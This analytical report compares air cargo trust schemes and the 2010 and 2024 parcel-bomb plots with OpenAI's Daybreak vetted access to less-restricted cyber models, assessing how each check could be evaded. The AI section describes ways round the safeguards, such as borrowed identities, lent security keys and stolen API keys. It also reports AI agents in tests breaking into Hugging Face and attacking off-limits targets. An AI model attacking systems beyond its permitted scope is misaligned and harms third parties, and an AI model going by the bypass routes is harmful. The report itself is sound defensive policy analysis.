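Much of the cargo flown into Europe starts in factories and warehouses that European authorities do not regulate, so the EU and the UK put the main responsibility on the airline. To bring in cargo from a non-exempt country, an airline needs a designation called ACC3 for each airport it flies from. Handlers in those countries can obtain a designation called RA3, which corresponds to regulated agent, and manufacturers can obtain KC3, which corresponds to known consignor.

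| Status | Who holds it | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|
| Known consignor | A business sending its own goods | Five years in the EU, 18 months in the UK |
| Regulated agent | A forwarder, handler or airline that secures cargo | Five years |
| Approved haulier (EU) | A road carrier moving secured cargo | Five years |
| ACC3 | An airline bringing cargo in from a non-exempt country | Five years |
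| RA3 | A cargo handler in such a country | Three years |
| KC3 | A business in such a country sending its own goods | Three years |

Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *United Kingdom ACC3 Scheme Guidance* (2021), the applicant chooses an independent validator from an official list and hires them to inspect its operation. This gives validators a commercial reason to be lenient. They must sign a declaration of independence, but that only partly remedies the problem. However, the British authorities make the final decision and expect enough detail to judge the case themselves.

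The validator normally has to visit the airport or warehouse and watch staff screen real cargo. The report records which machines they use, whether anyone tests the machines daily, and how the company protects the cargo between screening and loading. It also covers background checks, which should at least establish a person's identity and last five years of employment. If security falls short on any main objective, the airline gets no designation until it proves it has fixed the problem. Since January 2026, the EU has required the validator or the authority to watch screening dogs at work before an airline or handler abroad can get approval to use them for EU-bound cargo. The validator must also record whether the dogs' certification involved real explosives.

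Once approved, the airline must screen all its cargo except what an RA3 or KC3 has already secured and has been protected since. Before accepting such cargo as secure, the airline checks that the paperwork carries the supplier's identifier and that the database lists the supplier's status as active. If either check fails, it must treat the cargo as unsecured. The database shows whether a supplier has lost its approval, but not whether someone else has copied a genuine supplier's identifier. Only checks on the delivery and the packaging might catch that.

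If an authority finds a serious problem, it asks the company to fix the problem by a deadline and deactivates the company's status if it does not. The company must then go through designation again to regain that status. The authority must also confirm that other approved companies in the same supply chain still meet the rules, which is sensible because they may have been accepting the failed company's cargo as secure.

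When the pandemic made site visits difficult in 2020, the EU let authorities grant temporary designations of up to six months to companies that already held the status or had recently held it. A company had to show that a visit was impossible for reasons beyond its control, confirm that its security programme was up to date and sign a declaration. For airlines, the authority also had to carry out at least three checks at the European airports where the cargo arrived. The exception kept many approvals from expiring while inspectors could not travel, but authorities relied largely on companies' own statements and past records during those months.

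The UK has its own ACC3 scheme but may accept an EU validation report instead of requiring a new visit. It decides case by case, considering the age of the report and the threat at the location. Accepting the report spares the airline a second inspection of the same warehouse, but an error in the report could carry over into the UK approval.

### Enforcement and cost

The formal penalties for a dishonest applicant look serious. British regulators can remove a company from the list of known consignors for giving materially false information. Since 2024, the criminal offences in the main part of the Aviation Security Act on protecting aircraft have also applied to listed consignors.

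There is little public record of enforcement. According to the aviation minister's annual report to Parliament (Kane, 2025), the UK had 428 regulated agents and 373 known consignors at the end of 2024, and inspectors served no formal enforcement notices on anyone in aviation in 2023 or 2024. Known consignors could be served these notices only from June 2024, so their record covers just seven months.

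The British report records no formal notices in two years, while American inspections from 2003 to 2005 found violations in more than 40 per cent of visits to forwarders. British forwarders may be more careful, but the figures also measure different things. American inspectors counted every breach they found and settled most of them through advice. The British report counts only formal notices, so it leaves out removals from the list and problems that an auditor resolved on the spot. The lack of notices is equally weak evidence that companies are complying and that inspectors are too soft.

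Costs fall hardest on small businesses because many of the expenses are about the same whether a company sends ten boxes a year or ten thousand. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's (2025) charging scheme includes an application charge and an annual charge for known consignors. Known consignors must also pay for training, recruitment checks and any locks, fences or tamper-evident packaging the site lacks. Overseas applicants for the three designations have also had to pay since April 2026, according to the Authority's *UK ACC3 scheme*.

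Extra cost was one of the most common worries in the 2023 consultation and at a meeting to which the Department for Transport invited all known consignors. The department expected the new regulations to add no cost, since known consignors already had to be on an official list. Only 12 companies answered the written consultation. Seven were known consignors, which had already decided that the status was worth paying for, so the answers provide little evidence about businesses that had looked at the requirements and decided not to apply.

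Those businesses can still send goods by air, because known consignor status is voluntary. A company that sends a few parcels a month will probably find it cheaper to have a forwarder X-ray them.

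## The 2010 and 2024 parcel attacks and the handling of unknown senders

A person who sends two parcels a year has no security programme and no warehouse for an auditor to visit. The cargo system treats them as unknown and relies on screening the parcel. Attackers got past this system in October 2010 and again in July 2024, both times by handing devices to ordinary parcel companies. Governments responded to the first attack mainly by collecting data on shipments before loading. After the second, the United States and Canada also began asking how long the sender had been a customer.

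An AI company could easily ask the same question about an account, because it already knows when the account opened and how much its owner has used it. How useful the answer is depends on who the attackers are and how they prepare, and the two parcel plots left a good deal of evidence on both.

### Two parcels from Yemen

In late October 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen sent two parcels from Sanaa through UPS and FedEx, addressed to Jewish organisations in Chicago. Each held a bomb in a printer cartridge. In *Case 36*, Mueller and McClure (2014) reconstruct their routes from press reports. One parcel travelled via Cologne to East Midlands Airport in England. The other left Sanaa on Qatar Airways and got as far as Dubai, via Doha. Investigators thought the group wanted both bombs to explode in mid-air over the American east coast.

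The plot failed because a member of the group talked to Saudi intelligence. McClure identifies him as a former Guantanamo detainee who had rejoined al-Qaeda after his release. Mueller leaves open whether he was working for the Saudis or lost his nerve and defected. The head of Saudi intelligence warned a senior White House official, and the informer supplied a tracking number.

British officials used that number to find the first parcel in the early hours of Friday 29 October, aboard a UPS cargo plane at East Midlands. They set up a cordon, searched, found no bomb and lifted the cordon. At about nine in the morning, officials in Dubai found the second parcel on a FedEx plane. By one in the afternoon the British had put their cordon back, and they eventually found the device they had missed.

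For the rest of the day nobody knew how many more there might be. American fighter jets escorted an Emirates passenger flight into New York because it had a parcel from Yemen on board. FedEx suspended all shipments from Dubai. Investigators checked its planes at Newark and Philadelphia and found nothing.

The checks that relied on examining cargo had failed, and both bombs crossed several borders by air before anyone found them. The first search at East Midlands is the more worrying failure because the searchers, unlike a screener at a busy hub, knew which parcel to examine and had good reason to think it held a bomb.

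An informer saved the aircraft, helped by the tracking numbers that parcel companies assign to everything they carry. Without the tracking number, officials might have had to search every parcel that had recently left Yemen. Mueller notes that the group tried again in 2012 and that a Saudi agent inside the group foiled that attempt too. Intelligence work succeeded both times, but no government can count on having someone inside the next group.

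The plotters had probably practised in September 2010, when somebody sent parcels of books, religious literature and a computer disk from Yemen to the United States by express delivery. American intelligence officials intercepted the parcels and suspected a dry run by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. The senders could have tracked them online like any other customer. The officials' suspicion evidently did not lead anyone to stop the parcels used in the actual attack a month later.

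The group later claimed that the operation had cost it $4,200 and would cost its enemies billions in extra security. These figures are propaganda, but the imbalance is real, because an attacker pays for one parcel while a new check on unknown senders also applies to all their harmless parcels.

### Bans with an exemption for known consignors

Britain stopped unaccompanied air freight from Yemen and Somalia within days. It also banned large toner cartridges from air cargo unless they came from a known consignor. A manufacturer with an approved site could still ship its cartridges by air, but a small shop selling the same ones could not.

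In an emergency, known-consignor status saved time and also determined who could keep shipping a product at all. The exemption kept legitimate trade moving while the government worked out what had gone wrong. It was reasonable on the evidence, since the bombs had come from unknown senders rather than from inside an approved factory. The ban on cartridges was a weaker measure, because an attacker can choose a different object next time.

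The EU's more lasting response was ACC3 validation of airlines flying in cargo from abroad.

### Scoring shipments before they fly

In December 2010, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the TSA started a voluntary pilot called Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS) to identify dangerous parcels before takeoff. ACAS became compulsory for airlines on 12 June 2018. It assesses information about cargo, and the cargo is physically screened only if that information looks wrong.

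GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) describes the process. Before loading, the airline sends CBP six items: the air waybill number, the shipper's name and address, the recipient's name and address, a description of the goods, the number of packages and the total weight. A computer system compares these with law enforcement and intelligence data and applies secret "targeting rules", which describe patterns officers consider risky. If the system raises no flag, the airline may load the goods.

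If it does raise one, an analyst reviews the shipment by hand, using other sources, including classified intelligence. The analyst can clear the shipment, or hold it and send the airline a referral. In the referral, the analyst may ask for missing information, require the airline to screen the goods, or forbid it to load them.

ACAS works alongside the distinction between known and unknown shippers. In 2021 the TSA required airlines to screen all cargo from unknown shippers on cargo aircraft bound for the United States. Cargo from known shippers and forwarders needed no additional screening on those aircraft unless a piece exceeded a certain weight. The ACAS data check covered both groups, so the authorities had some chance of noticing an odd shipment from a customer with a good record.

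GAO examined a random sample of 3.28 million shipments, 2 per cent of those flown into the United States in 2019. It estimated that the system sent 0.42 per cent to analysts for manual review and that CBP placed holds on about 0.001 per cent. FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs* gave the share held as 0.0001 per cent, a tenth of GAO's estimate and well outside its margin of error.

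The sample implies roughly 164 million shipments a year. Analysts would have reviewed nearly 700,000 of them and held about 1,600, or four or five a day. Most of the reviews had little to do with terrorism. Of the 0.42% of shipments that were reviewed, 0.27 percentage points had no active targeting rule or other risk tool attached. According to CBP, this could happen when an airline left out some information and later supplied it, because the shipment stayed on the list until an analyst cleared it.

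CBP officials said that most shipments came from known, high-volume shippers, and that they had refined the rules so analysts spent less time on low-risk cargo. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it also means less scrutiny of the senders an attacker would most like to imitate or recruit.

Nobody knew how well the rules worked. CBP periodically reviewed each rule's referrals, the examination results and intelligence agencies' views of the threat. Officials told GAO that they did not think a systematic statistical analysis was possible, given the particular circumstances behind each rule. A more basic difficulty was that the data contained no confirmed bombs. FreightWaves reported that CBP had never had to issue an order not to load. Officials therefore could not measure how often they would miss a dishonest shipper, although they could measure how often they inconvenienced honest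 ones.

CBP compiled data on trends across all ACAS shipments and gave them to the TSA's intelligence office, but the TSA branch that assesses the risk from inbound cargo did not receive them. CBP officials told GAO they had been unaware of this.

### Flagged cargo that flew anyway

A hold helps only if the airline deals with the problem before take-off. *CBP’s ACAS Program Did Not Always Prevent Air Carriers from Transporting High-Risk* (2020), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, tested whether airlines did. The auditors drew a random sample of 309 of the 1,579 referrals that CBP sent in fiscal years 2017 and 2018. Airlines had not fully resolved 138 of the 309, or 45 per cent.

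The auditors counted a referral as unresolved if the airline answered late, used the wrong screening method, or did not tell CBP which method it had used. Of the 138 referrals, 26 were only late, 77 had only a problem with the method, and 35 had both. In one case the airline resolved the referral more than nine days after the flight left.

The headline figure probably overstates how often airlines handled cargo dangerously. Airlines had not reported a screening method for 70 of the 138 referrals, and they may have screened some of those shipments properly. Much of the sample also dates from the voluntary pilot. The 42 cases in which airlines used a method that did not meet the requirements for high-risk cargo are harder to excuse. Two of the airlines that had historically received the most referrals routinely searched the goods by hand, which the TSA had not approved for this purpose.

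DHS OIG compared the pilot with the first months after the programme became compulsory in June 2018 and found that compliance had got worse in all three areas it tested. CBP had given airlines a year to adjust before it enforced the rule, and it sent no notices of non-compliance in that year. Staff said their priority had been to bring new airlines into the programme. CBP had no complete system for checking what airlines did with a referral and relied heavily on the airlines themselves.

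CBP also needed to know when each aircraft had left to tell whether an answer had come in time, but it had no departure message for 21 of the 309 referrals. CBP and the TSA accepted the audit's four recommendations. All four were still open in March 2021, although CBP had taken steps towards meeting them.

The analysts flagged about one shipment in every hundred thousand, but often could not show that an airline had examined it correctly before departure. Better targeting rules would not have fixed this, because the authorities still depended on airlines with schedules to keep to examine the flagged shipments.

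### The parcels from Vilnius

Terrorists used air freight again in July 2017, shipping partly assembled bomb components from Turkey to Australia for use on a passenger flight. An attack in 2024 led to changes in the rules for unknown senders.

On 19 July 2024 a man in Vilnius sent four parcels containing incendiary devices, according to the Lithuanian investigation. Two went to Britain on DHL cargo aircraft and two to Poland on lorries belonging to the parcel company DPD. Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026) describes what happened to each parcel. The first caught fire at Leipzig Airport early on 20 July, shortly before workers were due to load it onto its next flight. The second burned in a lorry in Poland during the night of 21 July. The third reached Britain and caught fire about a day later in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham. The fourth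 malfunctioned, which allowed officers to recover it.

Nobody appears to have died, and chance had much to do with that. According to BNS's *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026), a senior DHL security director testified in Vilnius on 3 August 2026 that the aircraft at Leipzig should have left at 5.30 in the morning and the parcel ignited at 5.43. "We were lucky that the plane was late," he told the court. ntv's *Verspätung verhinderte Feuer an Bord von DHL-Frachtflugzeug* (2026) observed that the attacks could have ended far worse than the public had known.

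The director also admitted that DHL's precautions had not been good enough. The company X-rays parcels but had not noticed the devices. DHL has since tightened its rules.

In 2021, GAO had found a related gap in the TSA's testing of a new air cargo scanner. The TSA could not use live explosives in a working parcel depot, so it relied on the manufacturer's test kit, which showed a green, yellow or red light. It had not confirmed that a green light meant the scanner would detect a bomb as reliably as it had in the laboratory. The scanner was a different type from an ordinary X-ray unit, and nothing suggests that DHL used it in Vilnius or Leipzig. But the audit shows that a regulator may know little about how reliably the equipment used to screen unknown senders' parcels detects bombs in practice.

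Records were more useful than screening, as they had been in 2010. The container at Leipzig held 140 shipments, and DHL records exactly where each one sits, so once investigators knew where the fire had started, they could identify the parcels there. DHL traced the parcels from both fires to Vilnius and passed its findings to the Lithuanian authorities.

### The people on trial

Five men aged between 23 and 69 are on trial in Vilnius for terrorist offences. They hold Lithuanian, Ukrainian or Russian citizenship, and one is both Lithuanian and Russian. All have pleaded not guilty. Lrytas' *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla* (2026) reported on 7 October that the court was still going through video and audio recordings and that the next hearing was due a week later.

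Lithuanian investigators attribute the plot to Russian military intelligence. They say the defendants were operatives and middlemen, and that the organisers are in Russia, out of reach. Reuters' *Russian couple sentenced for spying in Poland after parcel blast probe* (2026) notes that Moscow has repeatedly denied such accusations. A wider Lithuanian inquiry has identified at least 16 people from several countries who organised, planned or helped with attacks. Recruiters often chose socially vulnerable people, kept in touch with them through Telegram and paid them in cryptocurrency.

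One defendant told the court how he was recruited. He said he had gone to Kaliningrad to be with his mother, who had cancer, and had advertised online for work, planning to use his dual citizenship to carry goods between Lithuania and Russia. A man who called himself Tomas answered the advertisement and sent him to Lithuania to hide SIM cards and, on another trip, to collect a package from a storage unit and leave it in a park. He received 50,000 roubles, about 500 euros, for a trip. He said he knew he was breaking the law and thought drugs might be involved, but did not know he was working for a terrorist group.

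He has an obvious interest in seeming ignorant, and the court has not yet decided whether to believe him. But his account fits what the investigators say about the network, which divided the work into small jobs, so each person knew very little.

Courts elsewhere have already convicted people in related cases. On 9 July 2026 a court in Sosnowiec, in southern Poland, convicted a Russian man of spying and of taking part in a plot to send a parcel bomb by courier. Nasz Dziennik's *Śląskie* (2026) reported that he got seven years and that his wife got three for helping with the spying. Prosecutors said the parcel dated from July 2024 and was found in a courier company's warehouse in central Poland. The Polish reports do not connect it to the four parcels sent from Vilnius.

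The third case, in Stuttgart, involved no explosives. Three Ukrainians had sent parcels containing GPS trackers from Germany to Ukraine. According to the Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot*, the court believed the Russian organisers wanted to use these shipments to find opportunities for later sabotage. The court was not fully convinced that the three had been spying for Russia, according to MOZ's *Prozess in Stuttgart* (2026), but it convicted one young man of working as an agent. Schurter (2026), in *Russlands hybrider Krieg gegen Europa*, gives the sentence as 15 months.

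### The established business relationship test

In late 2024, the TSA used its emergency powers to issue two sets of orders to airlines, covering passenger and cargo flights to the United States. *The Transportation Security Administration's Response to the Cargo and Mail Security Threat* (2025), a United States paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, explains both sets of orders.

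One directive required airlines to send analysts more data through ACAS than the original six items. The technical work took time, and the other directive was largely a stopgap until it was done. It required extra security measures for certain shipments from people without an "established business relationship" with the airline or a regulated agent.

Canada adopted a similar test with specific thresholds of 90 days of account or payment history and six shipments. Anyone who did not meet them counted as an unknown sender, whatever their reasons for sending a parcel. The emergency rules covered cargo from 55 countries of origin.

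This is a much weaker form of trust than known-consignor status, and is closer to the early American Known Shipper programme. But customers who passed the 2024 test gained less than known shippers once had, because passing exempted them only from the added emergency measures, not from the usual screening rules.

Some carriers embargoed affected cargo, and the industry objected to the rules. The test was awkward to apply because an airline often receives goods from a forwarder that has combined parcels from dozens of customers, and the airline may never have heard of any of them. The forwarder knows its own customers, but some of them also collect parcels for other people. Somebody has to find out whose history counts and pass the answer along before the flight leaves.

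Even with perfect records, the number of shipments from new senders would be a problem. If newcomers had sent one in a hundred of the shipments entering the United States in 2019, airlines would have had to treat 1.6 million shipments differently, about a thousand times as many as CBP put on hold. The burden would also have fallen on people who had done nothing to attract suspicion, such as a family sending a birthday present or a small firm shipping its first foreign order.

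The TSA let the business-relationship directive expire in May 2025. In its paper, the TSA says that it reviewed the threat, talked at length with industry, and considered how hard the measures were to carry out and whether they were still effective. It also says the measures had produced "improved security outcomes". It sent airlines a circular recommending the relevant measures as best practice.

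It can make sense to drop a rule that worked if the benefit no longer justifies the trouble. But the TSA gives no figures for the improvement. It does not say whether the extra measures found anything dangerous, or whether airlines just screened more parcels and the agency counted that as a better outcome. Screening more parcels is easier to achieve and measure than finding dangerous ones. A voluntary circular will also have the least effect on the carriers that found the rule most burdensome.

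The directive on data stayed in force, and the TSA expected to keep it until CBP made the extra items a permanent part of ACAS. The TSA has also updated its screening procedures for shipments that ACAS flags. Over the longer term, it wants better detection equipment first, then guidance and training for the people who use it. It acknowledges that international mail needs more work, and it encouraged other governments to build systems like ACAS.

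The TSA has kept the emergency measure that requires more data about each shipment and no longer requires the other, which sorts shippers by how long they have been customers. Convenience may be part of the reason, since computers can process more data fields without delaying cargo.

### What a sender's history would have revealed

The test did not exist in 2010, and the parcels sent from Vilnius in 2024 were going to Britain and Poland, so the North American rules would not have covered them. The test can still be applied to each plot in hindsight.

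The Vilnius sender would probably have failed the known-customer test. According to the indictment, he used a false identity, and a newly invented customer has no 90-day payment history. The Yemeni plotters might have failed as well. They seem to have sent a few harmless parcels in September, less than 90 days before the October attack. Unless other parcels went unnoticed, they had also sent fewer than six shipments.

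Failing the test, however, leads only to extra security measures. In 2010, a deliberate search of the right parcel missed the bomb at first, and in 2024, X-rays missed the devices. A different method might have done better, and the TSA's circular suggests that the agency thinks some of the measures help. But the history test only selects which parcels get extra measures, and those measures still have to detect any device inside.

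If the attackers had known the rule, they could have met it by sending six ordinary parcels over three months. This would have cost very little, even for a group that claimed to have spent only $4,200 on its whole operation. Attackers also have reason to send harmless parcels anyway, to learn the routes and timings. The suspected dry run of September 2010 and the GPS parcels from Germany both served that purpose, and each would have begun to build the shipping history needed to pass the test.

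Waiting carries risks for an attacker. Every shipment leaves a record of a payment and a destination, and perhaps an image on a shop's camera. Three more months also give an informer more time to talk, and an informer stopped the bombs from Yemen. American intelligence officers had intercepted the September parcels. If someone had looked at who sent them and watched for the next one, the practice run could have exposed the attack. Investigators can therefore use a history of shipments even when it is no evidence of the sender's honesty.

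Somebody can also open an account under an invented name in January and have a respectable record by April, because the test measures how long the account has existed and doesn't check whether its owner is real. Checking identity documents would make this harder, but it would also give the organisers a reason to use a real person.

The network behind the 2024 parcels was already recruiting people who had something useful to offer. By his own account, the man from Kaliningrad advertised his services and offered a second passport that made crossing the border easier. A customer with a five-year-old courier account and a hundred ordinary deliveries also has something to offer. At about 500 euros a job, the organisers could have looked for such a person among small online sellers short of money. They could also have tried to steal an established customer's login details.

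Identity checks do little to deter an organiser who never appears in the records. The alleged sender and middlemen are in court in Vilnius, while the men who investigators say gave the orders are in Russia. Losing a recruit cost them a few hundred euros, and the recruit's real name on a label would have led the police only to the recruit.

A recruit might also not know what is in the box. Someone who believed they were posting cosmetics for an employer would answer a clerk's questions honestly, show a genuine passport and have a history with the courier. Only examining the parcel or receiving a warning from someone else could then lead to it being stopped.

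## OpenAI's Daybreak access tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme lets approved customers get answers to security questions that the company refuses to give anyone else. To approve a customer, OpenAI looks mainly at who they are, what work they do and how well they protect their account, whereas the emergency cargo rules of 2024 required airlines to find out how long a sender had been a customer.

### From an ID check to Daybreak

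The programme grew out of a simpler check that OpenAI introduced in April 2025, when it began verifying organisations that use its API. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, verification required a government-issued identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. OpenAI may now reject an applicant whose selfie does not match the document's photograph.

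The 90-day limit slows anyone who wants to repeatedly open replacement accounts, although borrowed documents would let them avoid it. The check also covers only one person, not the colleagues who will use the model. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that the check was a "baby step" because criminals can hijack the credentials by taking over a machine as it logs in.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of hacking exercise, rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot meant to reduce refusals for verified security workers. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. All users were still prohibited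 from stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the company had trained to refuse less. OpenAI wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". But an OpenAI policy plan described tiers that also depended on "mission need" and "defensive impact". An identity check cannot measure either, so somebody at OpenAI has to judge how useful an applicant is.

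OpenAI introduced the Daybreak tiers on 10 August 2026. A few days earlier, it had delayed its next model, Astra, because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI was starting with a small number of approved customers because of the harm the model could do if misused. Other companies were taking similar steps. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), Google had prioritized vetted defenders when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, and a week later Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program.

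### What each tier unlocks

The table shows the access tiers as they stood at the end of November 2026. The first three columns are based on OpenAI's main Daybreak help page, and the last also uses OpenAI's launch posts and troubleshooting advice.

| Access | Who may apply | Models with reduced refusals | What stays blocked or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nobody needs to apply | None | Many dual-use requests, such as writing an exploit for a published flaw |
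| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Attacks on live systems, even as a test; credential theft; malware deployment |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses, with a few individuals as exceptions | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Requests that look abusive or too ambiguous; any work on systems without permission |
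| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that get a separate approval | The Red models and GPT-6 Cyber | As for Red, plus API requests from unapproved networks by default |

Classifiers outside the model may block a request, or the model may refuse it because of its training. Blue relaxes the classifiers but does not change the model's training.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the effect with a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses a user's request for a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It declines to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to do so, although the request contains only a web address and no evidence that the user owns the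 site. The example is OpenAI's own and probably simplified, but permission to attack a system seems to depend largely on the approved customer's word.

OpenAI has measured the gap between the tiers on its hardest requests, which include bypassing logins and chaining several exploits together. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it reported how often each model completed them:

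| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because most refusals come from the model's own training. OpenAI intends Blue to refuse these requests, so the test shows little about how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work, and the announcement gives no refusal rate for that. With Red, very few refusals remain. An impostor with Red access could presumably expect about the same 95 per cent, so safety at that level depends mostly on admitting the right customers and noticing quickly when one misbehaves.

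An impostor with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber would gain a lot. OpenAI used the model to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which an attacker could have combined to break out of one of the engine's protective barriers. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder greater control of a machine. An honest customer can use the same ability to get such flaws fixed. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model took less than a day to finish jobs that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of intermittent attempts.

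The restricted models are not always much more capable than the public ones. OpenAI said it trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive. It says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Riley reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. Ordinary customers can already use Astra with standard safeguards, so anyone who bypassed those safeguards would get much of what Red customers have without applying. OpenAI says Astra resists such attempts much better than its predecessors. It has also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, which in effect creates a level below standard access.

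Blue has become less attractive with the newest models. Its customers get standard safeguards on Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, with a partial exception for staff of companies that also hold Red approval. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. In August, it described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but individuals can no longer apply for Red. For now, independent researchers can get fewer refusals only on older or smaller models.

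### How an individual gets in

An individual needs a paid plan and must set up the account's security before the identity check. OpenAI requires a physical security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps to log in. The secret that proves the key is genuine must never leave the device, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI also checks the key's model when the user registers it, and currently rejects two models from one manufacturer. It first announced a deadline of 1 September 2026, but later gave existing members until 1 October.

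Applicants then go through an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check is run through Persona, a verification company, and combines a government document, KYC checks and other signals such as the health of the user's device. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Support staff cannot overrule a rejection or explain the checks behind it. This makes the checks harder to study and evade, but it also leaves honest applicants without an explanation when they are rejected.

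The document check is good evidence that a real adult applied, but not that the person works in security.

The key links later logins to the account that passed the check. Someone who tricks the user into revealing a password still can't get in without the device. OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the login methods, which closes a common way around such protection, and a user who falls back on a recovery key must wait 48 hours. But the key only shows that somebody has the device. A verified researcher who was short of money could lend it out, just as an established courier customer could lend out an account. The key also does little against an intruder who controls the computer after its owner has logged in.

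### How an organisation gets in

A company first fills out a form about its security work, its planned uses and the OpenAI account it expects to use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona then emails the company's contact, asking them to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of KYC. OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks and tells the company whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

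These checks can establish that a business exists and plausibly does security work, but they reveal much less about the employees it picks to use the model. The onboarding guide mentions no background checks on these employees, whereas everyone with access to a known consignor's air cargo must pass at least a pre-employment check. Companies that use Red must have their staff log in through their single sign-on system. In May OpenAI allowed organisations to attest that their logins resist phishing, which is easier than giving everyone a key but depends on the organisation telling the truth.

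An approved company must still switch Daybreak on. For API access, one of the account's owners must enable it for a named project, which is a compartment with its own access keys, the strings of characters that software sends with each request. The account's default project can never have Daybreak, so a company can keep its public products separate from its security work. OpenAI can tell from the key which project a request belongs to, but not who sent it, because anyone with a copy of the key can use it unless something else stops them.

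Even in an approved project, reduced refusals have to be turned on. Software using the API must include a setting that selects Blue or Red, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, must turn on a switch. Staff therefore work under standard safeguards by default, which prevents accidental use of the reduced refusals. The setting is not evidence of the sender's purpose, because a thief with the API key can include it too.

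By default, GPT-6 Cyber also restricts API requests to network addresses that OpenAI has approved for the customer. A stolen key won't work from the thief's home, but an intruder in the company's network or a dishonest employee at their desk can still use a key.

OpenAI also wants to see how customers use their access. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, and a project with zero data retention generally needs an extra setup, Private Safety Processing, before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. In April OpenAI warned that it might see less of who was using its models and why when requests came through another company's platform. Four months later it made both tiers available on Amazon's cloud service (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Customers there still need OpenAI's approval, but that approval does not determine how much of their later use OpenAI can see.

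None of these checks on customers would stop a model from attacking the wrong target on its own. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the new model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Riley describes a test in which the model had a difficult task and was surrounded by easy but off-limits targets. GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in none after OpenAI added safety instructions. The result is encouraging, but the user still sets the scope. If a dishonest customer lists a stranger's server as a permitted target, even a model that obeys the scope perfectly will attack it.

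### The ban on outside customers

OpenAI limits Daybreak access to the approved organisation's internal use, so the organisation may not resell it, build it into a product or pass other people's requests through it. Without this rule, one approved company could serve hundreds of people OpenAI had never checked. Separate projects make the rule easier to follow, but a company could still break it by sending a customer's question from its approved project, and OpenAI would have to detect this from the traffic.

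The rule is awkward for firms that sell security testing to other companies. On its main help page, OpenAI lets customers test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, but in its onboarding guide it excludes "externally offered security services". These firms can instead use a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI lets approved partners build its cyber models into products for their own customers. In the managed-services version of the programme, OpenAI expects the partner's trained staff to operate the model and customers to receive only the results.

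In the managed service, people the partner has trained use the model. A product gives its users more direct contact with the model, so the safeguards the partner builds into it matter a great deal. OpenAI's engineers help with those safeguards, but the partner knows its customers far better than OpenAI does. OpenAI is in a similar position to the American airlines that accepted a forwarder's word about a shipper.

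### A verification error and missing figures

OpenAI found a technical issue in its verification process, corrected it and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised, saying "This was our error", and emailed the account holders to ask them to verify again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

OpenAI has not explained the fault or said how many accounts it affected. The demand for a new check suggests that some people got in without properly passing the first one, though they may have passed and OpenAI could no longer rely on the record. Either way, they faced fewer refusals for a time because of approvals that OpenAI later withdrew. A security key would not have helped, because it protects an approved account even if the account holder should have failed the first check.

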